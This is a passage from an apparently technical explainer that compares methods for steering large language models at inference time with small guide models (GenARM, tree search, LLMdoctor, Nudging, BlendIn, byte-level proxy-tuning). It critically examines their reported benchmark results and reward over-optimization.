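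Xu and colleagues show that a reward required to be a log probability can still rank the answers to a prompt in any way that an unrestricted reward can. For any reward *r*(*y*), we can define a model that gives each answer *y* a probability of exp(*r*(*y*)) divided by the sum of exp(*r*(*z*)) over all answers *z*. Its log probability is *r*(*y*) minus a constant, so it ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as *r* does. However, the proof is about whole answers, and GenARM still picks one token at a time, so it has the same lookahead problem as logit arithmetic.

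### How far a 7B judge carries

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences between answers, and used it with instruction-tuned Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the guided models with the same Tulu 2 models after direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's own weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

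On AlpacaEval 2, with the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model as the opponent, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the instruction-tuned model and the DPO version. With GPT-4 as the opponent, it closed over 60% of the gap in length-corrected win rate but only 50% in raw win rate.

The ranking of the methods also depended on which model they were compared with. Best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model did worse than GenARM when both were compared with the small Tulu 2 model. Against GPT-4, it had a higher length-corrected win rate than GenARM and even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the correction rewards. GenARM won when they compared the two methods' answers directly. It also needs only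 one answer from the large model instead of 16, which is a good argument for its efficiency. The evidence that it gives better answers is weaker, because the ranking depends on how the test treats length.

The operator can combine guides, as with logit arithmetic. Xu and colleagues steered a 65-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter guides, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

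### Searching a tree of answers

Weak-to-strong search can't go back to a version it has discarded. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, keep every version in a tree so that the search can return to it. They use Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind computer programs that play Go. In each round, the software picks a promising unfinished answer, has the large model extend it in several ways, and scores the new versions with the small pair's log ratio. It then passes the best of these scores back up the branch. The choice of where to search next depends on

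*R* + *c* × *P* × √*N*<sub>parent</sub> / (1 + *N*) × (1 + *w* × *H*)

*R* is the best score found on the branch so far, *P* is how likely the large model was to write that branch, and *N* is the number of times the search has visited it. *H* is the large model's uncertainty about what to write, and *c* and *w* are constants. The second part of the formula steers the search toward branches it has rarely visited, especially where *H* is high.

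On summaries with Llama-3-8B, passing back the best score mattered much more than the uncertainty term. Replacing the best score with an average reduced the result from 2.18 to 1.46 on the reward model's scale, while leaving out the uncertainty term reduced it only to 2.12.

For general requests, Ding and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the guide and the base model Llama-3.2-1B as its twin, the combination Zhou and colleagues hadn't tried. The table shows scores from UltraRM-13b, a reward model that wasn't used in the search, and higher scores are better.

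| Model | Alone | Weak-to-strong search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (the guide) | −6.13 | | |
| Llama-2-7b, base | −9.56 | −8.72 | −8.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | −9.15 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | −3.89 | −3.44 | −3.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.45 | −1.44 | −1.96 |

Tree search beat weak-to-strong search on six of the eight models that Ding and colleagues tested, including some from other families. But both Llama base models still scored below the 1-billion-parameter guide, so an operator with either one would get better answers by running the guide alone. A second reward model gave the same count and also scored both Llama base models below the guide.

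The likely reason is that a base model seldom writes the opening of a good assistant's answer, so a small model judging its text rarely has a good opening to choose. In Fei and colleagues' experiments with Nudging, where the small model writes the missing words, the guided base models did much better than the small models guiding them. The tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that judging works better when the large model already behaves like an assistant.

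### Deciding which tokens deserve the credit

GenARM learns from judgments of whole answers, so it has to work out which tokens made an answer good. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, argue that it gives credit to words such as "and" just because they appear in preferred answers. They get token scores from the large model instead. They prompt it once to be helpful and once to leave out important information, and compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each token of an existing answer:

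difference = |log *p*<sub>helpful</sub> − log *p*<sub>unhelpful</sub>|

A token gets no reward if the difference is small. If it's large, the reward is positive when people preferred the answer and negative when they rejected it. A small model then learns from these rewards and guides the large model much as in GenARM. The large model helped determine which tokens matter, so this judge isn't purely a weak one.

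LLMdoctor used a 7-billion-parameter model to guide a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and reached a length-corrected win rate of 82.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.0% for full tuning with DPO. Shen and colleagues conclude that their guide surpasses full tuning. But the difference amounts to about four of the 805 prompts and is smaller than the standard error of each win rate, which is around 1.4 points.

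The opponent was also the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, which loses to both systems about four times out of five. Once an answer is clearly better than the weak opponent's, improving it further can't add much to the score, so two systems can have almost the same win rate even when one is clearly better. This matters in practice, since GenARM's results looked less favorable against GPT-4. LLMdoctor's 82.5% win rate shows that it greatly improves on a small instruction-tuned model, but not that guidance equals direct tuning at 70 billion parameters.

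Shen and colleagues also prove that if the guide's influence grows without limit, the large model chooses whichever token the guide ranks first. They present this as a weakness of earlier methods, but LLMdoctor multiplies the two models' probabilities in the same way, so the proof applies to it as well. At moderate strengths, the large model still affects which token is chosen.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* trains a judge to estimate, from any point in an answer, how good the finished answer will be. Earlier training of this kind taught the judge to give every prefix of an answer the same score as the whole. The new method requires only that the judge's estimates average out to the answer's reward, so they can differ from token to token. With Qwen3-1.7B, the new method raised the reward on general requests from 1.81 to 5.53, while the older training raised it to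 3.13. Scoring unfinished answers with a reward model meant for whole ones, as ARGS does, lowered it to −9.57.

The software consults this judge only where the large model is uncertain. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and efficiency, and steering as few as 20% could make Qwen3 models match their developer's own aligned versions. However, the judge has as many parameters as the model it steers, so these results don't show that a small judge would be good enough.

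### When a higher score means a worse answer

Every judge makes mistakes, and choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers the judge overrates. Suppose 70% of a large model's answers to a question are ordinary and deserve 5 out of 10, 29% are good and deserve 8, and 1% are confident nonsense and deserve 1. The judge scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the nonsense 10. The table shows what happens when the software picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers.

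| Answers to choose from | Nonsense chosen | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.92 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.36 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.11 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.27 | 3.56 |

Choosing from a few answers helps because it replaces ordinary answers with good ones. But with 100 answers, at least one is usually nonsense, and the judge picks it every time. The judge's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so anyone who looks only at that score will believe the answers are still improving. Researchers call this over-optimization.

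Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected answers with the smaller ones. The small judges' scores kept rising, while the large judge's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the large judge's score followed a simple curve:

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

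Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each judge. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Larger judges allowed more selection before the curve began to fall, which is a concern for any method that relies on a small judge.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be proved about this, and part of the answer is a simple limit on the judge's error. The software can choose an answer only if it is among the *N* samples, so selection makes any answer at most *N* times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the judge's average squared error on the large model's ordinary answers is *ε*², its average squared error on selected answers is at most *N* × *ε*². The average size of the error is therefore at most √*N* × *ε*. In the example above, *ε*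 is 0.9, so the limit for 100 answers is 9 points, and the judge's actual overestimate is 5.7 points.

The answer also depends on coverage, which is how often the large model writes the kind of answer we want. If such answers are rare, *N* has to be large to find one, but a large *N* also gives the judge more chances to err. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as *N* grows, and that even with the best choice of *N*, it can do worse than another method could with the same judge. They propose such a method, which limits how strongly selection favors high scores, and prove that more samples don't make it worse.

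Searching by chunks can select much more strongly for high scores from the judge than best-of-N does. If the large model writes four versions of each chunk and the software keeps one, a given chunk can become up to four times as likely as it was under the large model alone. Over ten chunks, a complete answer can become up to 4<sup>10</sup> (more than a million) times as likely, while choosing between four complete answers can make one at most four times as likely. Real searches stay far below this limit, but the compounding helps explain why Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger steering isn't always better. Tree search adds to the risk of favoring text the judge has overrated, because it passes back the highest score it finds, and an unusually high score is more likely than an average one to be a mistake.

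Strong guidance can cause obvious failures. When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on AlpacaEval prompts at its usual strength, it wrote gibberish, and they had to reduce the strength from 1.5 to 0.4. Subtler failures are harder to detect because the judge and the evaluator often share the same biases. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers. If GPT-4 overrates some style, a guide trained on UltraFeedback can learn to favor it, and the benchmark will count this as an improvement. *Sparse Junction Steering* has a similar weakness, since the reward model that scores its results comes from the same series as the one that trained its judge. Human ratings or tests with verifiable answers would better expose over-optimization.

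### Training on the judge's scores

An operator who trusts the small pair's scores can train the large model on them once and then run the large model alone. Zhou and colleagues tried this by using their GPT-2 pair's log ratio as the reward for reinforcement learning on two larger base models. Both learned to write more positive movie reviews than the guide did. Giving the reward every few tokens worked better than giving it only at the end, because each reward was tied to a specific part of the review. Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and writing positive reviews is an easy task.

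*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids reinforcement learning. It trains the large model so that its own log ratio on example answers matches the small pair's, by minimizing the square of

*γ* × log(*π*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) / *π*<sub>large</sub>(*y*)) − log(*π*<sub>guide</sub>(*y*) / *π*<sub>twin</sub>(*y*))

where *π*<sub>new</sub> is the large model during training and *π*<sub>large</sub> is the same model beforehand. If *γ* is 1 and the match is perfect, *π*<sub>new</sub> is the model that logit arithmetic aims for, so this method tries to store in the large model's weights what logit arithmetic recalculates for every token.

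*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) instead uses the small pair to write the answers that the large model is trained on. At each step it favors tokens to which the guide gives a much higher probability than its twin does, so the answers contain more of what alignment training added and less of the small model's ordinary noise. This is closer to the original weak-to-strong experiments, but it first uses the log ratio to clean up the weak model's output.

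Training the large model removes the need to run the small models and discard unused text, but it also makes the judge's mistakes harder to undo. An operator who finds that a search favors confident nonsense can reduce the number of samples or replace the guide the same day. After training, that preference is in the large model's weights, and correcting it requires training again.

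## Does it work between different model families?

Guidance would save the most work if one small aligned model could guide large models from any developer. Fei and colleagues consider a developer who has aligned a small model to unusual requirements and then wants to use a newer, stronger base model from another family. The developer could keep the small model as the guide and replace only the large one. This can fail because the two models divide text into tokens differently, a technical problem that has several solutions. It can also fail because the guide's words don't help the large model, which is harder to foresee.

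### When two models split words differently

Developers build each vocabulary from their own sample of text, so the same word can become different tokens in different families. For example, the large model might represent "refuse" as one token, while the guide splits it into "ref" and "use". Logit arithmetic can't combine their scores for this word, because the guide has no score for "refuse" and the large model has none for "ref".

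The simplest solution is to combine the models' probabilities only for tokens that are in both vocabularies, but this can distort the result. Suppose the large model gives "refuse" 60% and "help" 40%, while the guide gives "ref" 70% and "help" 30%. Only "help" is shared, so the software would choose it even though both models give refusal a higher probability. Real vocabularies share many tokens, which makes this error less likely. *To Intervene or Not*, which combines models over their shared tokens, reports an average overlap of roughly 50% or more in its main tests.

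Nudging avoids the problem of mismatched tokenizers by passing whole words to the base model, which splits them into its own tokens. *ALIGNBEAM* similarly converts the guide's token into text and then into the large model's tokens. Methods such as weak-to-strong search also avoid the problem, because their small models only score text.

Logit arithmetic uses the guide's probabilities for the alternatives as well as for the word it chose. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* makes different models' probabilities comparable by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one English letter, while a Chinese character usually takes three. All models can share the same 256 possible bytes. In the example above, both models begin with a space. The large model then gives "r" a probability of 60% and the guide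 gives it 70%, so the software can combine their predictions without knowing how either model would split the word.

The conversion is harder when the text so far ends in the middle of a word. After "Hello", OLMo2-1B gives the single token "world" a probability of 3%. If the software instead gives the model "Hello" and "wor" as two tokens, the probability of "ld" is only 0.05%. The model has learned from text in which "world" is always one token, so it has never seen the word split this way. The method therefore considers every valid way of dividing the text into tokens, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text so far. The probability of the next byte *b* is

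*P*(*b*) = *P*(text so far followed by *b*) / *P*(text so far)

where each probability on the right is the sum over all valid token sequences that begin with that text. After "Hello wor", for example, the token "world" counts toward "l" and the token "work" toward "k".

This method hardly changes the model's predictions. On English text, OLMo2-1B had an error of 0.87 bits per character when it used the method to predict one character at a time, and 0.85 when it predicted ordinary tokens (lower is better). The main drawback is speed. English tokens in this test averaged about 4.5 characters, so writing a byte at a time takes several times as many steps.

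### Borrowing a guide from another family

Fei and colleagues guided Gemma-2-27b with three different models, two of them from other families. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks.

| Guide for Gemma-2-27b | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, guided | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7 | | 17.7 |
| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
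| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Directly tuned Gemma-2-27b, no guide | | 85.4 | | 75.1 |

On MMLU, the guide's family made little difference, and all three guides closed between 81% and 86% of the gap. On GSM8K, the Gemma guide closed 86%, the Llama guide 74% and the OLMo guide 47%. But the Gemma guide is also much better at math on its own, so its lead may not be due to sharing a family with the base model.

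With the Llama guide, Gemma-2-27b did better than Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 48.5 on GSM8K and 57.4 on MMLU. A developer who had only Llama-2 guides could therefore benefit from switching to a newer base model. But the guided model's GSM8K score of 65.3 is less impressive to someone choosing among Gemma models, because it is 20 points below the directly tuned Gemma-2-27b and barely above Gemma-2-2b-it alone. The low base score also makes the guide's contribution look larger than it was, as Song and colleagues' result with worked examples showed.

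Byte-level proxy-tuning gives stronger evidence. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* used OLMo2-1B-Instruct and its untuned version, OLMo2-1B, to guide Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Llama-3.1-8B alone | OLMo 2 guide alone | Guided Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, five worked examples | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, no examples | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

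On GSM8K, the base model had already been given five worked examples showing what an answer should look like. Guidance still raised its score by 21 points, to well above what either model achieved alone. But on AlpacaEval 2, the guided model only equaled its guide, so there was no sign that the larger model's knowledge had helped. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so we can't calculate gap closed. In *To Intervene or Not*, that model solved 87% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, which suggests that direct tuning still has an advantage.

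The guide can come from another family too. Ding and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its untuned version to guide a tree search over answers from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The search raised Qwen's score from 0.90 to 1.33 on one reward model and from −3.05 to −1.02 on another. Even unguided, Qwen scored above the guide, which got 0.64 and −6.13. Two Llama base models guided by the same pair scored below the guide. In these tests, how well the large model already answered mattered more than whether it was related to the guide. Ding and colleagues also report that the search remained effective with the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the guide.

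They give a condition under which a small pair's judgments would carry over exactly. It requires that, for some positive number *k*,

*π*<sub>guide</sub>(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>tuned large</sub>(*y*)<sup>*k*</sup> and *π*<sub>twin</sub>(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>large</sub>(*y*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Dividing the first relation by the second and taking logarithms gives

small pair's log ratio = *k* × large pair's log ratio + a constant

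The small pair would then rank all answers to a prompt in the same order as the large pair, even if their vocabularies differ. Models with different training data are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, but the ranking still holds if the errors are small compared with the differences between the candidate answers. Checking this for a new base model requires first tuning it directly, which guidance is supposed to avoid.

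### A test of nine pairs

*To Intervene or Not* tested the Nudging procedure more broadly. It paired each of three guides (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1b-it and Qwen3-1.7B) with each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B-Base), giving three pairs within a family and six between families. It also included the directly tuned versions of the base models. The six benchmarks covered math, general knowledge, science questions, common misconceptions and safety.

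The results varied greatly, and some pairs did worse than the base model alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the pairs on samples of 100 questions.

| Guide and base model | GSM8K, base alone | GSM8K, guided | TruthfulQA, base alone | TruthfulQA, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama guiding Llama | 11 | 58 | 58 | 51 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 | 59 | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 | 27 | 58 | 48 |
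| Gemma guiding Gemma | 32 | 66 | 40 | 43 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 | 67 | 40 | 47 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 | 54 | 40 | 40 |

On GSM8K, the Llama and Gemma guides worked about as well with each other's base models as with their own. These four pairs closed 62% to 65% of the gap to the directly tuned models, which scored 87 and 86. The Qwen guide closed only 21% with Llama and 41% with Gemma, even though it was the largest of the three guides. On TruthfulQA, every guide lowered Llama's score, including the one from its own family. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 13-point drop with the Gemma guide is more convincing than the 7-point drop with the Llama guide.

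Sharing a model family doesn't guarantee that a guide and a base model will work well together. The Qwen guide did worst with the Qwen base model, where the researchers report failures on all six benchmarks. They don't explain why, but Qwen base models may already answer well without help. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B outscored an aligned 1-billion-parameter Llama. If Qwen3-8B-Base is similar, a small guide has little to add and can easily make the answers worse.

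The researchers suspected that mismatched vocabularies caused the failures. To check, they generated 100 tokens under guidance for each pair and counted how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. This overlap did not correlate with performance on any benchmark at a statistically significant level. A stricter version, which replaced the top 50 with the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the base model's probability, gave the same result.

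Nine pairs are too few for this to be strong evidence. With that many, a correlation has to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant, and a study this size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about three times in four. The test also measured how closely the guide's suggestions agreed with the base model's predictions, not how many tokens the two vocabularies shared. It therefore can't rule out that vocabulary matters, but it does show that agreement is not a strong enough predictor to be useful on its own.

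### What a high intervention rate means

The intervention rate predicted scores better. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the safety benchmark XSTest, pairs in which the guide intervened more often had significantly lower scores. Pairs with rates above about 20% generally scored poorly. With Gemma-2-9b on the full GSM8K test, for example, the Llama guide intervened at 10% of tokens and the pair scored 59%, while the Qwen guide intervened at 23.5% and the pair scored 50%.

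*To Intervene or Not* explains this as a chain reaction. The guide intervenes when the base model is uncertain, which happens at hard steps where the guide may be uncertain too. If the guide then writes a plus sign where the problem needs a minus, the base model has to continue from that mistake, becomes uncertain again and triggers another intervention.

But the correlation could have other causes. The nine pairs aren't independent, because each guide and each base model appears in three of them. If the Qwen guide is poor and is also used often, it could produce much of the pattern by itself. A hard task could have the same effect, since it makes a base model less certain and less accurate with any guide.

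To find out whether frequent intervention was itself the problem, the researchers rejected all further guidance once the rate passed 15%. GSM8K scores fell for all four pairs they tested:

| Guide and base model | Usual rate | No limit | Limited to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | about 22% | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 23% | 54 | 46 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 15% | 59 | 55 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | about 10% | 67 | 58 |

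They conclude that a high rate is a symptom of bad guidance, not the cause of poor results. The test is inconclusive because the limit also hurt a pair whose average rate was already below it. If the software calculates the rate as the answer grows, a single guided word at the start makes it 100%, and the limit then blocks guidance in the opening, where a base model needs it most. A fairer test would remove interventions at random throughout the answer.

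Another of the paper's experiments better supports the same conclusion. With the Qwen guide and Llama base model, the researchers raised the confidence threshold below which the guide contributes from 0.3 to 0.5. This makes the guide contribute more often, yet accuracy rose from 25% to 32% on GSM8K, from 42% to 44% on TruthfulQA and from 50% to 55% on XSTest. If frequent intervention were harmful in itself, these scores should have fallen. However, this experiment used a modified form of guidance, and GSM8K accuracy didn't rise steadily, dropping to 12% at a threshold of 0.4.

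### Blending the two models' predictions

The modified method is called BlendIn. When the base model is uncertain, Nudging always writes the guide's word, but BlendIn mixes the two models' probabilities and writes the token that comes out on top. The guide's share of the mixture is

*w* = *g* / (*b* + *g*) + 0.1 × *s*

where *g* and *b* are the probabilities that the guide and the base model give to their own top tokens, and *s* is the base model's probability for the guide's top token. The software keeps *w* between 0 and 1. The new probability of each token is then

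*w* × guide's probability + (1 − *w*) × base model's probability

Suppose a math problem calls for a minus sign. The base model gives the minus sign a probability of 38% and the plus sign 10%, while the guide gives them 35% and 40%. Nudging would write the guide's first choice, the plus sign. In BlendIn, the guide's weight *w* is 0.40/0.78 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.52. The mixture gives the minus sign 36% and the plus sign 26%, so BlendIn writes the correct sign.

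If the guide instead gives plus 90% and minus 5%, *w* rises to 0.71, and the blend gives plus 67% and minus 14%. The formula measures the guide's confidence, not its accuracy, so BlendIn can't detect confident mistakes. Unlike logit arithmetic, it also doesn't subtract the untuned twin's predictions, so the blend includes the guide's gaps in knowledge as well as what it learned from tuning.

The researchers also tried a simpler filter that accepted the guide's token only if it was among the base model's likely choices and the guide was more confident than the base model. This mostly made results worse. With the Gemma guide and Gemma base model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 66% to 41%.

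They describe BlendIn's improvements over Nudging as consistent, with gains of up to 50%. These are relative gains on samples of 100 questions, so a "33%" gain on XSTest is an increase from three correct answers to four. The table compares results on those samples with results on the full tests. Each cell gives Nudging's accuracy, then BlendIn's.

| Guide and base model | Benchmark | 100 questions | Full test |
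|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | GSM8K | 27 → 31 | 29 → 29 |
| | TruthfulQA | 48 → 50 | 46 → 47 |
| | XSTest | 3 → 4 | 52 → 54 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | GSM8K | 54 → 56 | 50 → 50 |
| | TruthfulQA | 40 → 42 | 44 → 44 |
| | XSTest | 2 → 2 | 47 → 48 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | GSM8K | 67 → 67 | 59 → 59 |
| | TruthfulQA | 47 → 49 | 48 → 48 |
| | XSTest | 10 → 15 | 90 → 90 |

On the full tests, the largest gain is two points, and every gain is smaller than the margin of error. The 50% improvement on XSTest, from 10 to 15, disappears. BlendIn did no harm in these comparisons, but there is little evidence that it helps. Even the baseline is uncertain, because BlendIn with its default settings scores 12% on the full GSM8K test in the experiment with different thresholds, but 29% in the main results with the same model pair and settings.

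On XSTest, Llama guiding Gemma scored 10% on the sample and 90% on the full test, a difference far too large for chance. If one table counted refusals as correct and the other counted answers, the two scores for each model pair should add up to about 100%. They do for Llama and Gemma, but the Nudging scores for the two Qwen-guided pairs add up to only 55% and 49%. The small guides alone also scored between 94% and 96% on the sample, while the much larger directly tuned models scored 14% and 15%. *To Intervene or Not* doesn't explain these scores, and the scoring may have been inconsistent. Until someone explains the discrepancies, the XSTest results are not good evidence for BlendIn or for the link between intervention rates and performance.

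### Choosing a guide in advance

*To Intervene or Not* acknowledges that it can't predict whether a guide will suit a base model and that each pair still needs testing. The other evidence doesn't supply a rule either. Belonging to the same family didn't help the Qwen pair, the largest guide was the worst, and vocabulary overlap had no detectable effect. Fei and colleagues checked whether the small and large aligned models choose similar tokens, but this requires the large aligned model that an operator is trying to do without.

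The kind of text the large model writes may also matter. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), by the same researchers, examines base models fine-tuned for a specialized field. It finds that a general-purpose guide tends to keep writing when the specialized model would have stopped, adding unnecessary text to a correct answer. An ordinary base model often needs the guide in order to stop at the right point, so a guide that works well with one may fail with a specialized model from the same family.

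BlendIn estimates that a basic test of one configuration on 100 examples takes about five minutes. If the operator has correct answers for those examples, comparing the pair's score with those of the base model alone and the guide alone is more informative than the intervention rate. The rate is most useful when there are no correct answers, since the software can measure it on any set of requests. A rate above 20% is then a reason to examine the output more closely or try another guide, but a low rate doesn't show that the answers are good.

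## When does the small model hold the large one back?

With Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo, Nudging gave better results on average than the guide alone. But when Fei and colleagues used Llama-3-8b-instruct to guide the base model Llama-3-70b, the guide alone did better on many benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base 70B | 8B guide alone | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
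|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| SVAMP (math) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| MultiArith | 57.8 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 82.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Date Understanding | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |
| Last-letter puzzle | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

On GSM8K, the small guide alone closes 78% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one, but the guide and base model together close only 67%. Adding the 70-billion-parameter base model would therefore make an operator pay far more for worse answers. The pair's large lead on the last-letter puzzle is misleading, because the tuned Llama-3 models write the letters as capitals and the scoring counts capitals as wrong. Ignoring capitalization raises the directly tuned model's score from 2.7% to 94%. On two other benchmarks, guidance lowers the base model's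 score, from 89.6% to 84.3% on science questions and from 63.5% to 57.9% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.

Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's training after pretraining, which covered math, coding and reasoning as well as following instructions, so the small guide has skills that the large base model lacks. As evidence, they cite scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 8-billion-parameter guide solved 51.9% without examples, while the 70-billion-parameter base model solved only 41.4% with them. If the guide is better at math, letting the base model write steps of the solution hurts performance.

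This explanation fits MATH better than GSM8K. When prompted with Song and colleagues' four worked examples, the same base model solved 82.2% of GSM8K problems, well above the guide's score and almost equal to the directly tuned model's. The base model could therefore solve most of these problems, but the guide's words helped it less than the four examples did. Nudging's confidence rule may be partly responsible, because it never brings in the guide while the base model is confident, even if the base model is answering in the wrong way.

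### When a good attempt goes wrong

One of Fei and colleagues' test prompts asks for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70b alone made a reasonable start, with adjectives such as "young" and "yummy", before repeating itself. With a guide, it introduced the sentence politely and then wrote "You are a helpful assistant", copied from the prompt. The nudged Gemma-2-27b wrote the same sentence. OLMo-7b was uncertain at every token, so its guide wrote the whole answer and also got it wrong.

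This request was hard even for the directly tuned models. Gemma-2-27b-it came closest: only the last word of its sentence, "wise", broke the rule. But the example shows that a guide can interrupt a partly successful attempt that it can't complete itself. Fei and colleagues conclude that a guide should ideally fix what the base model does badly and leave its strengths alone. In both BlendIn and Nudging, confidence is a poor way to tell the base model's strengths from its weaknesses.

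### Why a larger guide barely helped Gemma-2

In another experiment, Fei and colleagues varied the sizes of the Gemma-2 guide and base models on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of science questions. With the base model fixed, the smallest guide worked about as well as the larger ones. Using a larger base model with the same guide improved results substantially. Fei and colleagues took this as further evidence that core abilities come from pretraining and that alignment adds only minor ones, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds.

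The Llama-3 results seem to contradict this, but both results make sense if the outcome depends on how much better the large model is than the guide at the task. The table gives estimates of this gap for GSM8K, based on the base model's scores with example answers in the prompt.

| | Llama-2 (7B guide, 70B base) | Gemma-2 (2B guide, 27B base) | Llama-3 (8B guide, 70B base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with example answers | 47.3 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
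| Guide alone | 25.5 | 63.8 | 73.3 |
| Base model's lead over the guide | 21.8 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| Nudging's gain over the guide alone | 20.7 | 10.8 | −4.8 |

Nudging gained less as the base model's lead over its guide shrank, and with Llama-3 the gain became a loss. Passing an answer back and forth between two models seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, so the large model's lead must be greater than that reduction. Using a larger Gemma-2 base model increases the lead, while a larger guide mostly adds skills that the base model already has.

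Three model families are too few to establish a rule, and the prompts differed. The Llama-2 figure comes from the general-purpose URIAL prompt and probably understates that model's ability. But the pattern suggests that Nudging will work less well as developers get better at teaching skills to small models, unless large base models improve as quickly.

### How a guide passes on its limits

A small guide can also hold back a large model that is much better at the task, because alignment training teaches the small model what works for a small model. Suppose a model can attempt a hard problem or decline it, with a reward of 1 for solving it, 0 for failing and 0.5 for declining. The small model solves the problem in 10% of its attempts and the large one in 90%. Before tuning, each model attempts the problem half the time.

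As the derivation of logit arithmetic showed, ideal tuning multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(reward/*β*). If *β* is 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2), or 7.39, for a solved problem, exp(0), or 1, for a failed attempt, and exp(1), or 2.72, for declining. The multiplier for attempting is the average over success and failure:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting | 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64 | 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75 |
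| Declining | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Chance of attempting after its own tuning | 1.64 / (1.64 + 2.72) = 38% | 6.75 / (6.75 + 2.72) = 71% |

Tuning makes the small model more cautious, which is sensible because it usually fails. Logit arithmetic applies this caution to the large model too. The tuned small model's probability divided by the untuned one's is 0.38/0.50, or about 0.75, for attempting and 0.62/0.50, or about 1.25, for declining. The large model starts with a 50% chance of each, so multiplying by these ratios gives it a 38% chance of attempting. Its own tuning would have made it attempt more often, but the small model's guidance makes it decline most of the time.

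The guide's signal contains the missing information, but it comes only after the software has chosen whether to attempt the problem, so that choice can't reflect how well the large model would do. Ideal tuning also raises the small model's success rate when it attempts the problem from 10% to 45%, so the guide strongly favors correct solutions over failed ones. The large model would benefit from this because it usually writes correct solutions. Logit arithmetic leaves out the lookahead factor *F*, which accounts for this benefit and is about 4.1 for attempting and 1 for declining. Including *F* would restore the 71%.

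### Guides for programming and single tasks

Liu and colleagues tested whether proxy-tuning can transfer skills as well as style. For programming, their guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on general code and then on Python. They made two more guides by training one copy of Llama-2-7B on 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and another on 7,500 math problems from GSM8K. The table shows how these guides worked with the base model Llama-2-70B. The first two rows are programming tests, scored by the chance that at least one of 10 attempts works.

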